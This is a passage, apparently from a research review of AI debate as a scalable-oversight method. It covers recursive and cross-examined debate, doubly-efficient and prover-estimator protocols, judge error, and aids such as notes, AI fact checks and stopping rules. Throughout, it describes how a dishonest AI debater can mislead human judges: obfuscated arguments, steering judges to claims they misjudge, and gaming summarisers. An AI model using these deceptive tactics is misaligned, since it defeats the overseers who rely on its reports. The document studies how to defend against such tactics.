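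In their experiments, however, optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs suggested that training the critic does matter, since fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The difference may come from how strongly each team optimised its debaters. As Wells and colleagues explain, choosing among drafts can only find arguments that the original model had a reasonable chance of writing, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually make a model produce arguments it would almost never have written. If a misleading argument appears in one draft in 10,000, a set of 16 drafts will include it about 0.16% of the time. A fixed critic may respond well to the usual drafts but be unable to rebut the rare one.

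The same limit applies to Khan and colleagues' result, since their strongest debaters chose among only 16 drafts. Researchers could extend it by saving copies of both debaters at several stages of reinforcement learning and having people judge debates between them on questions with known answers. If the judges' accuracy rose at first and then fell, researchers would know roughly how much training the debaters can receive before further training makes judges less accurate. They would also need to pair late copies of the dishonest debater with early copies of the honest one, to learn how far the honest debater can fall behind before judges start to choose the wrong answer.

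## Recursive protocols that show the judge only part of the argument

Forgotten qualifiers and clever rhetoric mislead a judge less when there is little to read, so in recursive debate the judge rules only on the last small claim in dispute. For example, a judge could in principle settle an argument about a large computer program by checking which version of a library it uses. Theorists have worked out in some detail when this should succeed, but mostly for a judge whose rulings are defined as correct.

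### Debate over a tree of claims

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100. Imagine that a debater, Alice, claims there are 26, and the judge has no time to count them. Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how an opponent, Bob, can lead the judge to the mistake:

1. Alice splits her total into two smaller ones, 15 primes from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100.
2. Bob disputes one of them. The range from 51 to 100 really contains 10 primes, so he chooses that one.
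3. Alice splits 51–100 in the same way, Bob disputes one of the new ranges, and they continue.
4. After six or seven choices, a single number is left. Alice says it is prime, Bob says it isn't, and the judge checks.

Alice can't avoid this by splitting her total cleverly, because the parts have to add up to 26, so at least one must be too high. The judge checks a few additions and one number. Even for all the numbers up to a trillion, Bob would need only about 40 choices.

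The judge follows one path down the tree of claims, and at each step needs to remember only the disputed claim and the two claims that Alice offers in support. An argument with 1,000 consecutive steps works the same way. Alice states the result after step 500, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they reach a single step after about ten such choices.

This depends on the rule that a debater who makes one false claim loses, however good their other points were. People may find this rule unnatural. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who hears a moving argument and a misleading one from the same debater might still side with that debater. A debater who changes their answer also loses. In the vacation debate, a debater who opened with Alaska and switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali would lose even if Hawaii were the best choice, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska.

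### What the complexity theorem assumes

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues used it to determine which questions debate could settle if an efficient algorithm took the judge's place. With one adviser, the algorithm can answer questions that it couldn't solve alone, provided their solutions are easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. With two debaters who take enough turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that would take an astronomical amount of time. This class includes counting primes and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves.

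The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judging algorithm never makes a mistake. It allows more turns for longer questions. It also lets the designer choose a different judging algorithm for each problem, whereas a person brings the same abilities to all of them. So the theorem shows that a judge doesn't need to see the whole tree, but not that a person would rule correctly on the part they see. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and leave the question about people to experiments.

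### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater can change what a claim means as the dispute narrows. For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10." There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), because the debater has counted 5 twice. Whichever range the opponent disputes, the debater says that it includes 5. The judge rules only on that range, where the debater's count looks right.

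Cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano's remedy, works like this:

1. Before choosing a range to dispute, the opponent questions a separate copy of the debater, which cannot communicate with the original.
2. The copy has to say where 5 belongs.
3. The opponent disputes whatever that answer makes false and quotes the answer to the judge.

The debater loses wherever they place 5. If it belongs only to the lower range, the upper range contains one prime instead of two. If it belongs only to the upper range, the lower range contains two primes instead of three. If it belongs to both, the ranges overlap and the debater can't add the counts together.

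Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that a developer can implement cross-examination with a language model by querying the same model again with earlier messages from the debate removed. The judge reads the disputed claim and the quoted answer, and doesn't have to remember how the debater used an ambiguous word earlier. But the honest debater has to notice the ambiguity in time to ask about it. In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE, including some with solutions far too long for the judge to read.

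An early experiment with an AI judge suggests that holding debaters to their claims helps the honest side win. Irving and colleagues had two programs each reveal three pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge, an image classifier. The honest side won 74.4% of the time when the dishonest side could change its false answer, and 88.9% when the dishonest side had to name that answer at the start. With six random pixels and no debate, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time.

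### Doubly-efficient debate

No real debater has the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE theorem assumes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate so that an honest debater with realistic computing power can win even if the dishonest one has no such limit. The judge's work also has to be small, which is the other efficiency in the name. In its simplest form, with cross-examination, it has three steps:

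1. Alice writes out her whole argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob reads all of it and either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and at the earlier results it uses, and rules on it.

The judge doesn't need to remember the rest of the argument. Bob does all the reading, so the protocol suits contracts and laws, where one misplaced comma in a very long document can cost millions. After training, the two systems still debate each new question, but without a human judge. The user trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob finds no flaw.

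People often disagree about a step, so another version of the protocol has Alice predict how their judgments will split. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has such a flaw. Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

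The number of human judgments in this version does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. It depends on K, a measure of how strongly the final answer responds to changes in people's judgments. The published protocol requires 192 × d² × log 100 judgments of the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. When the final answer simply repeats one human judgment, K is 1 and the formula gives about 20 million. These constants make the proof work, but nobody would use them in practice.

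A more serious drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. For the shop's books, she would need to supply evidence for all 128 entries, and the accountant could then find the false one by checking each. This avoids obfuscated arguments. But for a large software project, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works. Some true conclusions may also have no written argument that a person could check, even with unlimited time.

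### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursion but no longer require the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
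2. The prover breaks the main claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these, including how the truth of one affects the others.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They break that claim up in turn, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.
6. The judge rules on it. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction the prover said, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

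At every level, the system also compares the estimator's probabilities for the parts with the earlier probability for the whole. It rewards the prover for correctly predicting the direction of any mismatch.

This changes the outcome for the accountant, who knew that one of the 128 entries was false but not which. As the estimator, she says that the books as a whole are certainly not sound, that each half has a 50% chance of being sound, that each quarter has a 75% chance, and so on down to 127/128 for a single entry. All these figures are correct given what she knows. The prover doesn't know where the false entry is either, so any entry he picks has a 127/128 chance of being genuine. If he says that her last probability is too low, he gains 1/128 when the entry is genuine and loses 127/128 when it is false. On average he gains

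(127/128) × (1/128) − (1/128) × (127/128) = 0.

In the recursive debate described earlier, he would have won 127 times out of 128.

The judge reads only one entry and its evidence, so there is nothing to remember between rounds. The judge doesn't need to see the probabilities either, because the system does the scoring. But the ruling is very little help in working out who was right, since the judge will almost always find the entry genuine whether the books are sound or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that rewards averaged over many debates favour correct answers, but they don't prove that each verdict will. The protocol is therefore a way to train a system, and a single run would be of little use to someone who wanted a decision about one set of books.

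Honest provers also need arguments that tolerate small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The claim that all 128 entries are genuine is much more fragile. If the prover supports it with all the entries at once, ρ is 128, because a 1/128 chance of error in each entry can add up to certainty that one is false.

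When an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a correct argument the safer mistake. They also think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise human judgments all being right. For mathematical proofs, which can fail because of one step, they suggest that software could do the checking instead.

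Low stability also means that training takes more debates. With d levels of splitting, developers may need on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards show a useful difference between honesty and dishonesty. For seven levels, that is 128 debates if ρ is 2 and about 16,000 if ρ is 4. A person or a model of one judges each debate, so the total reading can still be large even though each debate requires little. The prover can't avoid this by splitting claims into many parts at once, because the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten.

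The original theorem contained an error caused by its definition of stability. A version dated July 2026 corrects the error, and the definition above comes from that version.

### Debate query complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced debate query complexity to measure how much a judge must read. It is the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to decide a yes-or-no question correctly whatever the dishonest debater does. The transcript can be any length, since only the bits that the judge inspects count.

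Their main method treats a computation as a circuit of s simple components, called gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If she has made a mistake, Bob names a gate where it occurs, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads Bob's message, then looks up three more bits, the output that Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. The debate query complexity is therefore at most

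log₂ s + 3,

or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. There is also a minimum. If the answer depends on every one of the n bits in the question, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n of them and the transcript combined, which is about 20 when n is a million. Letting the judge choose bits at random and accept some risk of error lowers this minimum by only about three.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if debate can settle a kind of problem efficiently, it can do so with a number of queries that grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. They say a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the computation. But 20 is the minimum, and their method would need about 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. Both numbers are tiny compared with the trillion entries that circuit's transcript would have.

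Most of the bits are an address that a computer could look up, so the count does not represent 20 human judgments. The judge only has to check one gate, which is easy because a gate follows a fixed rule. Deciding whether a study has a serious flaw also produces one bit, but it could take a person all afternoon. Debate query complexity measures how much the judge has to look at, not how hard it is to understand. The results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models among the open problems.

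A debate opponent may not always be necessary. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* used competing systems because the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful system fail when the computation depends on human judgments that nobody can write as a program. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly-efficient protocols with one system for such computations. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that both one-system and two-system analyses treat the human judgments as defining the correct answer. In real use, some of those judgments will be wrong.

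### How errors add up

If an answer requires 100 judgments, each with an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This is a problem for any method that combines the answers to many small questions and needs all of them to be right. Iterated amplification can have this problem because its final answer depends on the answers to all the parts. Debate appears to avoid it by sending the judge a single claim. If that claim were picked at random, the error rate would stay at 1%.

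But the debaters choose which claim the judge sees. Alice needed an extra prime below 100, and she could choose which number to call prime. The judge would immediately reject 80, but many people would accept 91 because it looks prime, though it is 7 × 13. Bob would have to challenge that number, since all her others would be correct.

The 1% error rate then gives little protection. If a false argument could end at any of 100 claims, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, there is a 63% chance that the judge would get at least one wrong. A liar who knew the judge's weaknesses would steer the argument to that claim, so the error rate would rise from 1% to 63%. With 1,000 possible endings, the liar would almost certainly have such a claim to use.

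Bob can sometimes correct the judge's mistake by explaining it. A judge who thinks 91 is prime can check in a few seconds that it is 7 × 13. The more dangerous errors are those that survive a short explanation, such as a false intuition about physics or a strong political belief. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether doubly-efficient debate could tolerate a judge who is wrong about some subset of claims. To try to address this, UK AISI has proposed letting a claim's attacker overwrite some of the judge's answers.

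Without an opponent, a person might try to compensate by checking more pieces. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a person who questions one model and accepts its claim only if it passes every check. More checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. The table shows what happens if a false claim passes each check half the time and the person wrongly fails a true claim 1% of the time.

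| Number of checks | False claim accepted | True claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | almost never | 63% |

Five or ten checks would be reasonable here, but a hundred would do more harm than good. Reviewers would make more mistakes as they tired, which is a reason to stop sooner. In one of the paper's examples, five small random checks of a matrix calculation met the chosen error limits, while redoing the whole calculation did not. But that result depended on assumed figures for how difficult each task would be, and nobody tested those figures on people.

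A small check must also be likely to find the problem. If a conference schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks one, an organiser checking at random would have to check 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding the broken one. An opponent who knows which one is broken could point to it immediately, and this is the main reason to include an opponent.

### What a single piece leaves out

Two clauses of a contract can each be fair and still be unfair together. One might let the customer cancel with a month's notice, while another makes the supplier buy a year's stock in advance. A judge who sees only one of these clauses will find nothing wrong. If the opposing debater disputes the claim that the two are compatible, the judge reads both. A contract with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a complete written argument would have to cover every combination that might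 conflict. Debaters who choose what to dispute don't have to list them all, provided the honest debater notices the conflict.

Small pieces of an argument can also contain words the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debate ends with an inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints," and a judge who has never heard of either can still see that the conclusion follows from the statements before it. They expected this example to make readers uneasy, and a dishonest debater could hide a flaw in an inference that only looks valid. They raise a similar doubt about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. This is enough in theory, but people may make more mistakes when they judge that way.

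Some questions have no obvious parts, and the accountant can't turn her experience into a list of claims for a layperson to check. Other questions have parts that are hard to weigh against each other. For the second kind, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine through a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

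Evidence from different branches may also overlap, like the papers with a shared mistaken assumption that Bowkis and colleagues warned about. If two independent studies each favour an answer by 6 to 1, together they favour it by 36 to 1, and someone who began at 50% should be 97% confident. If both studies used the same data, the second adds nothing and the right figure is 86%. A judge who sees only one of the studies cannot discover the overlap. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can represent it by giving the studies linked probabilities. In the original form of recursive debate, the opponent would have to dispute the step that combines the studies, and the judge would have to understand why counting the same data twice is a mistake.

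Chance events cause a related problem. A debater might claim that 100 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads. A judge who looks at any one toss will find heads plausible, though the chance of all 100 is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could do the same in a simulation of the future, by choosing random events that are each believable but together make the debater's preferred outcome almost certain.

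### Trials with people

There are few experiments on these protocols, and the most relevant one had discouraging results. In 2020 William Saunders and other researchers tested factored evaluation, in which each person judges one step of an argument without seeing the rest. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the judges caught some invalid arguments, but their ratings of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. One would expect this kind of failure if individual steps are harder to judge than the theory assumes. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge a single step that an opponent had picked out and explained.

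Barnes and Christiano's project tested recursive debate with people. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer to a tricky physics question more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could avoid questions and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. The researchers then made the debaters choose one disputed claim for each new round.

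The project's researchers also added cross-examination and thought that it helped. They were mostly trying out rules among themselves, so this was an impression and not a measured effect. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers used substitutes such as teams of two. Judges were supposed to decide who had won the last round but could look back at earlier rounds for context, so the project didn't test whether people can judge the last claim when they see nothing else.

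The papers that introduced doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate offer proofs, but no one appears to have tried either protocol with human judges. Trials of prover-estimator debate would be expensive because each ruling reveals so little about which debater was right. Doubly-efficient debate would be easier to test, with the story questions researchers already use. One debater would write out a full argument and the other would dispute a step. Some judges would see only that step, and others would see the whole argument.

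## Memory aids and rules for reaching a verdict

Recursive protocols help the judge by leaving out most of the argument. A judge who reads a whole debate needs other help, such as tools that make the exchange easier to remember or check, or rules about when to decide. Each addresses a particular error. For example, notes can keep a judge from forgetting evidence, but they can't supply a passage that neither debater quoted.

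| Aid or rule | Error it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Verified quotes | Misquotation | In use in debates, effect not measured |
| Quotes listed in story order | Losing track of the order of events | In use in debates, effect not measured |
| Taking notes | Forgetting evidence | Better recall among mock jurors |
| AI summary or argument map | Losing the thread of a long exchange | Still a proposal for debate |
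| AI fact check | Believing a false claim | Mixed results with human raters and AI judges |
| AI advice on what to check | Missing the weak point of an answer | No benefit in one experiment |
| Stating an opinion first | Deferring to an AI system | Mixed results with people taking AI advice |
| Considering the opposite | Confirmation bias | Indirect |
| Compulsory extra round | Deciding before hearing a reply | Still a proposal |

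### Verified quotes and the quote panel

Michael and colleagues' platform checks each quotation against the story and numbers its place in the text, so the judge knows the debater didn't make the passage up and can ask for the words around it. But the check doesn't cover what debaters say about each other. If one writes that the opponent conceded a point in the first round, the judge has to remember or scroll back. A platform could verify quotations from earlier speeches in the same way, which would address source errors and forgotten wording more directly.

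Genuine quotes can still mislead judges. Human consultants quoted more new text from the story per round (402 characters) than two human debaters combined (362), yet judges were less accurate with the consultants. This is probably because there was no opponent to quote the passages the consultant left out.

A panel beside the transcript lists both sides' quotations in the order they appear in the story. Debaters quote passages in whatever order suits their argument, so it can be hard to tell from the transcript alone which event came first. In the debate about Pashkov, the spy who sold weapons to some Cubans, one debater quoted the friendly sale and the other quoted later scenes in which he framed the buyers. When the judge finally chose the right answer, one reason they gave was that all the honest debater's evidence came later in the story. The honest debater had also pointed this out,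 so the judge may not have needed the panel to notice it.

The panel might also reduce the advantage of a well-ordered story, because it puts both sides' evidence in one sequence. Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors favoured whichever side presented its evidence in the order of events. The panel would help less with a story told in flashbacks, and a debate about twenty scientific papers has no natural order.

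The experiment can't show how much either feature helps, because judges had both in every session. In the closest comparison, by Parrish and colleagues, judges did better with quotations and 90 seconds of the story than with the 90 seconds alone. So selected passages are useful, but we don't know what checking or ordering them adds. Researchers could measure the panel's effect by hiding it from a random half of the judges.

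### Taking notes

Forgetting evidence can change a verdict. *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials* (Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Costabile and Klein in which just over a fifth of mock jurors forgot that a wiretap had recorded the defendant confessing to murder. Those who forgot were less likely to convict.

Thorley, Baxter and Lorek, in *The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval*, tested whether notes help by showing 130 people a 30-minute video of a real murder trial. One group took no notes, two wrote on blank paper, and two used a notebook with a section for each witness and separate headings for the prosecution's and the defence's questions. When the video ended, the researchers took the notes away from one blank-paper group and one notebook group. Hope, Eales and Mirashi (2014) had earlier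 tested the same kind of notebook in *Assisting Jurors*.

People with the notebook wrote down 26% of the 210 pieces of information in the trial, compared with 15% for people with blank paper. All four groups of note-takers later recalled more than the group without notes, including those who no longer had their notes. Writing things down therefore helps people remember them, probably because they have to connect and organise what they hear. Keeping the notes gave a clear further benefit only to people with the notebook. Lorek and colleagues found similar results with blank paper. Note-takers recalled about 20 pieces of information and the others about 15, and keeping the notes made no significant difference. Thorley (2016) found in *Note Taking and Note Reviewing Enhance Jurors' Recall of Trial Information* that reviewing notes before the test also helps.

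Note-takers in the first two studies convicted about as often as everyone else, and in the one by Thorley and colleagues they were no more confident. Notes could still have helped them judge. People usually split fairly evenly over this trial, so notes could have moved some from guilty to not guilty and others the opposite way, with little effect on the conviction rate. An older experiment had a better measure, which was how well mock jurors distinguished between four plaintiffs whose injuries differed in severity. It used a two-hour recording of the plaintiffs' lawsuit against a chemical company, and jurors who took notes made better distinctions when they assigned liability and compensation.

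Lorek and colleagues report that the odds of a guilty verdict roughly doubled with each extra piece of incriminating evidence a participant recalled, and roughly halved with each extra piece in the defendant's favour. However, participants gave their verdicts before the recall test, so they may have remembered evidence that fitted a decision they had already made, as the story model predicts. The paper also prints identical statistics for two separate experiments, apparently by mistake, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

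A debate judge has less need of notes as a record, because a transcript stays on the screen and a trial video doesn't. Notes might be more useful for the structure they provide. A form with a row for each disputed claim and a column for each debater would show which claims the other side had never answered. It would also record who said what, which people writing on blank paper often leave out. Thorley and colleagues gave credit for a fact even when participants didn't say who had stated it, so they didn't test whether the notebook prevents source errors. Notes can also preserve a misreading. A judge who writes "captain never suspected engineer" and leaves out "before the landing" will probably trust the note later.

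### Summaries and argument maps

An AI system could write the notes instead, as a summary or an argument map. An argument map is a diagram with claims in boxes and lines showing which claims support or count against others. Either could save a lot of reading, since a 10,000-word debate takes more than an hour to read and a 500-word summary takes about three minutes.

The judge saves this time by letting the summariser choose the gist. If the summary leaves out a qualifier, the judge has no sign that anything is missing. A map must also show how the claims are related, which may be what the debaters disagree about. In the vacation debate, the fact that the flight leaves in twelve days refutes the conclusion that the passport will arrive in time, but not the claim that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If the map shows the flight date as an objection to the two-week claim, that claim will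 look false even though it is true.

Summaries also allow a new form of judge hacking. If the judge reads only the summary, training will reward debaters for writing speeches that the summariser condenses in their favour, regardless of how a person would have judged the full speeches.

Designers could link every sentence of a summary to the words it condenses, and let each debater object to any part that misrepresents the original. The judge would then read the original only where the debaters disagreed about the summary. Like debate itself, this relies on an honest debater noticing what has been left out. Michael and colleagues suggest that better interfaces and AI assistance could improve on their results, but they didn't test either.

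### How much of an AI fact check to show

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an AI system's work a person should see. At Google DeepMind, they asked raters whether single sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model, were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. People did better than the assistant on these, where it was right only 60.5% of the time.

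One group of raters worked alone, and nine other groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. On the 280 sentences, raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only the search results and selected quotations. No other kind of help improved accuracy significantly.

Showing the reasoning and the verdict as well made raters much better when the assistant was right (86%, compared with 71% without help) but significantly worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On these sentences, a gain of 15 points where the assistant is right is worth about as much as a loss of 23 points where it is wrong, because

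0.605 × 15 ≈ 0.395 × 23.

Raters deferred to the assistant even though the researchers warned them in several places that it could mislead them. Raters shown only quotations did better when the assistant was right (79%) and no worse when it was wrong, perhaps because they still had to work out what the quotations meant. In the closest the study came to testing a summary, another group saw no verdict, only the reasoning, which summarised the evidence for each claim. These raters also did better when the assistant was right and did worse when it was wrong, though not significantly worse.

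The apparent benefit of quotations could be due to chance. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still produce a result this strong about 19% of the time. In a later round of the study, when the raters had more practice, their accuracy working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and showing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Most judges in the debate experiments were also practised, so an aid that helps beginners might do little for them.

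Jain and colleagues also combined people and AI by accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using the majority verdict of several raters. Accuracy over the whole set was 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the raters who saw quotations worked later, when the pool was more experienced, and unassisted raters later reached 90.3% in the same arrangement.

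Critiques have a similar limit. Jain and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise other models' output, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest research questions to help people check its answers, but the suggestions didn't help. People who saw them moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as people who didn't, and moved less towards its right ones. Some may have treated the suggestions as a checklist. One participant reasoned that if any result disagreed with GPT-4, its answer could be wrong, and then found that everything agreed. That agreement was weak evidence that the answer was right, because GPT-4 had also chosen the questions.

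### When a few fact checks do harm

In a small experiment from 2026, AI judges who could check a few facts did worse than those who couldn't check any, even though they were free to ignore the results. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, debated each of 106 questions about invented worlds three times. The judge couldn't see the description of the world but could ask another copy of the model whether particular claims matched it. One judge was the same model as the debaters, and the other was a much smaller one. The table gives the share of debates won by the dishonest side.

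| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Smaller model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge made few mistakes without checks, so the checks had many more right verdicts to overturn than wrong ones to correct. In about 60% of the cases where checks turned its right verdict into a wrong one, the checker had wrongly contradicted the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that an organisation had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said that the organisation had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The checker should have replied that the text didn't address the question, but it answered no.

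The smaller judge usually made another mistake: it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and treated the confirmation as support for that debater's answer. A judge of the vacation debate could make this mistake by confirming that Alaska has glaciers, which is true whichever destination is better.

Only 39 debates allowed twenty checks, so the perfect score there doesn't show that many checks are better than none. People might also use checks more sensibly than these models, which were not among the strongest of their time. Still, the first problem suggests that a checker should return the relevant passage instead of a yes or no, and passages also helped Jain and colleagues' raters most. To avoid the second problem, the judge could write down before each check which answer a "yes" would favour, and skip the check if it would favour neither.

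### Stating an opinion and considering the opposite

If judges state a probability before the debate, researchers can see which verdicts the debate corrected and which it made wrong. Stating a probability may also affect the verdict. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less likely to rely uncritically on an AI system's advice when they have to make an initial decision before seeing it.

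Stating a probability early is not enough by itself. All of Recchia and colleagues' participants gave one before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers. They knew little about the subjects, so few had an opinion of their own to compare with the model's. Judges of debates about unfamiliar stories also start near 50:50. They might gain more from committing to a standard of evidence, for example by writing down after the opening statements what kind of passage would change their mind. Judges who start with strong views may feel bound to defend whatever they state early.

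To reduce biased evaluation, a judge can "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons why the favoured answer might be wrong, or by asking whether the same evidence would seem convincing if it pointed the other way. In a debate, one debater always argues against the answer the judge prefers, so the judge already hears some of these reasons.

The nearest tests gave people an AI-written case for each answer. In Jain and colleagues' study, one group of raters saw two full reports on each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters did not defer to the assistant when it was wrong, but they did no better than unassisted raters when it was right, and they were significantly less accurate than the group that saw only quotations. Jain and colleagues think these raters may have ignored the reports. In Recchia and colleagues' study, one-turn debates didn't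 help people do better than the model alone. Seeing both cases may make people less deferential without making them better at telling which case is right. These are only indirect tests, though, because the two cases didn't respond to each other and nobody asked the participants to think of counterarguments themselves.

In consultancy, nobody argues for the other answer, so Michael and colleagues' judges advised constructing the most plausible story for it and asking the consultant for evidence against that story. An honest consultant can often refute a false story with a quotation, while a dishonest one has to argue against the truth and may reveal the deception. This advice came from discussions of past sessions, and the researchers didn't test it separately.

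### When the judge should stop

Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, log₂(p) minus 0.05 for each extra round, also gives judges a way to decide whether to ask for one. A judge who is 80% sure and stops now has an expected score, before any penalties, of

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72.

Without the minus sign, this is the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Each further round carries a penalty of 0.05, so the judge should continue only if the next round is expected to remove more than 0.05 bits. The exception is a less useful round that makes a later one useful enough to cover both penalties.

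A judge can't simply expect the next round to raise their confidence. Someone who is 80% sure and expects to be 85% sure after the next round should already say 85%. What they can expect is to move up or down. Suppose the round has a two-in-three chance of raising the judge to 90% and a one-in-three chance of lowering them to 60%. The average is still 80%, but the expected uncertainty falls from 0.72 bits to

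(2/3) × 0.47 + (1/3) × 0.97 ≈ 0.64.

The round removes about 0.09 bits of uncertainty, more than the 0.05 bits needed to justify it. If the round were equally likely to move the judge's confidence to 85% or 75%, it would remove only about 0.01 bits, and the judge should stop. Above about 99.4% confidence, less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remains, so even a round that settled the question would not be worth running.

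Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 per round so that a judge who was 90% confident would still have a reason to continue for a small gain. Judges in human debates gained 0.09 bits per round on average, compared with about 0.01 in both kinds of consultancy and almost none in AI debates. The average gain therefore exceeded the penalty only in human debates. The last round before a verdict may have added less than the average, because judges had already seen most of the evidence.

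These figures also depend on how well judges reported their confidence. If they had reported 84% confidence in every human debate, matching their actual accuracy, they would have gained about 0.37 bits per debate, or 0.14 per round. The same calculation for human consultancies gives about 0.04 bits per round, still below the per-round penalty.

Judges often stopped too soon, and Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of another round also discouraged them from continuing. Overconfidence probably contributed. A judge who reports 95% confidence believes that 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. If such judges are right only 88% of the time, the true figure is about 0.53 bits, so they have more reason to ask for another round than they think.

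Michael and colleagues propose a larger reward for correct verdicts and a rule that judges wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. A third of the wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who decided after a single round or immediately after switching sides. If the rule corrected all of these errors and caused no new ones, accuracy would rise from 84% to about 89%. The real gain would be smaller, since some of those judges would keep their wrong answer and the extra round would mislead others who had been right. The rule would also need a limit, because a judge who kept switching sides could never finish.

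An uncertain ending also gives debaters a reason to avoid claims that the opponent can refute, because they might always face another reply. A fixed number of rounds may prevent early stopping, but it lets a debater save a false claim for the last speech.

Researchers could test the compulsory round with little extra work by recording the verdict when a judge asks to stop, showing that judge one more round, and comparing the two verdicts. They would have to add the round at random and unannounced, so that the debaters don't treat it as a chance to lie without consequences.

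## Panels of judges and weighting by confidence

Notes, quotations and stopping rules help individual judges. Developers could also ask several people to judge the same question and combine their verdicts. This works well when the judges make different mistakes, because those who are right can outvote the one who is wrong. If most of them make the same mistake, a panel is more likely than a single judge to reach the wrong verdict.

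### Majority voting

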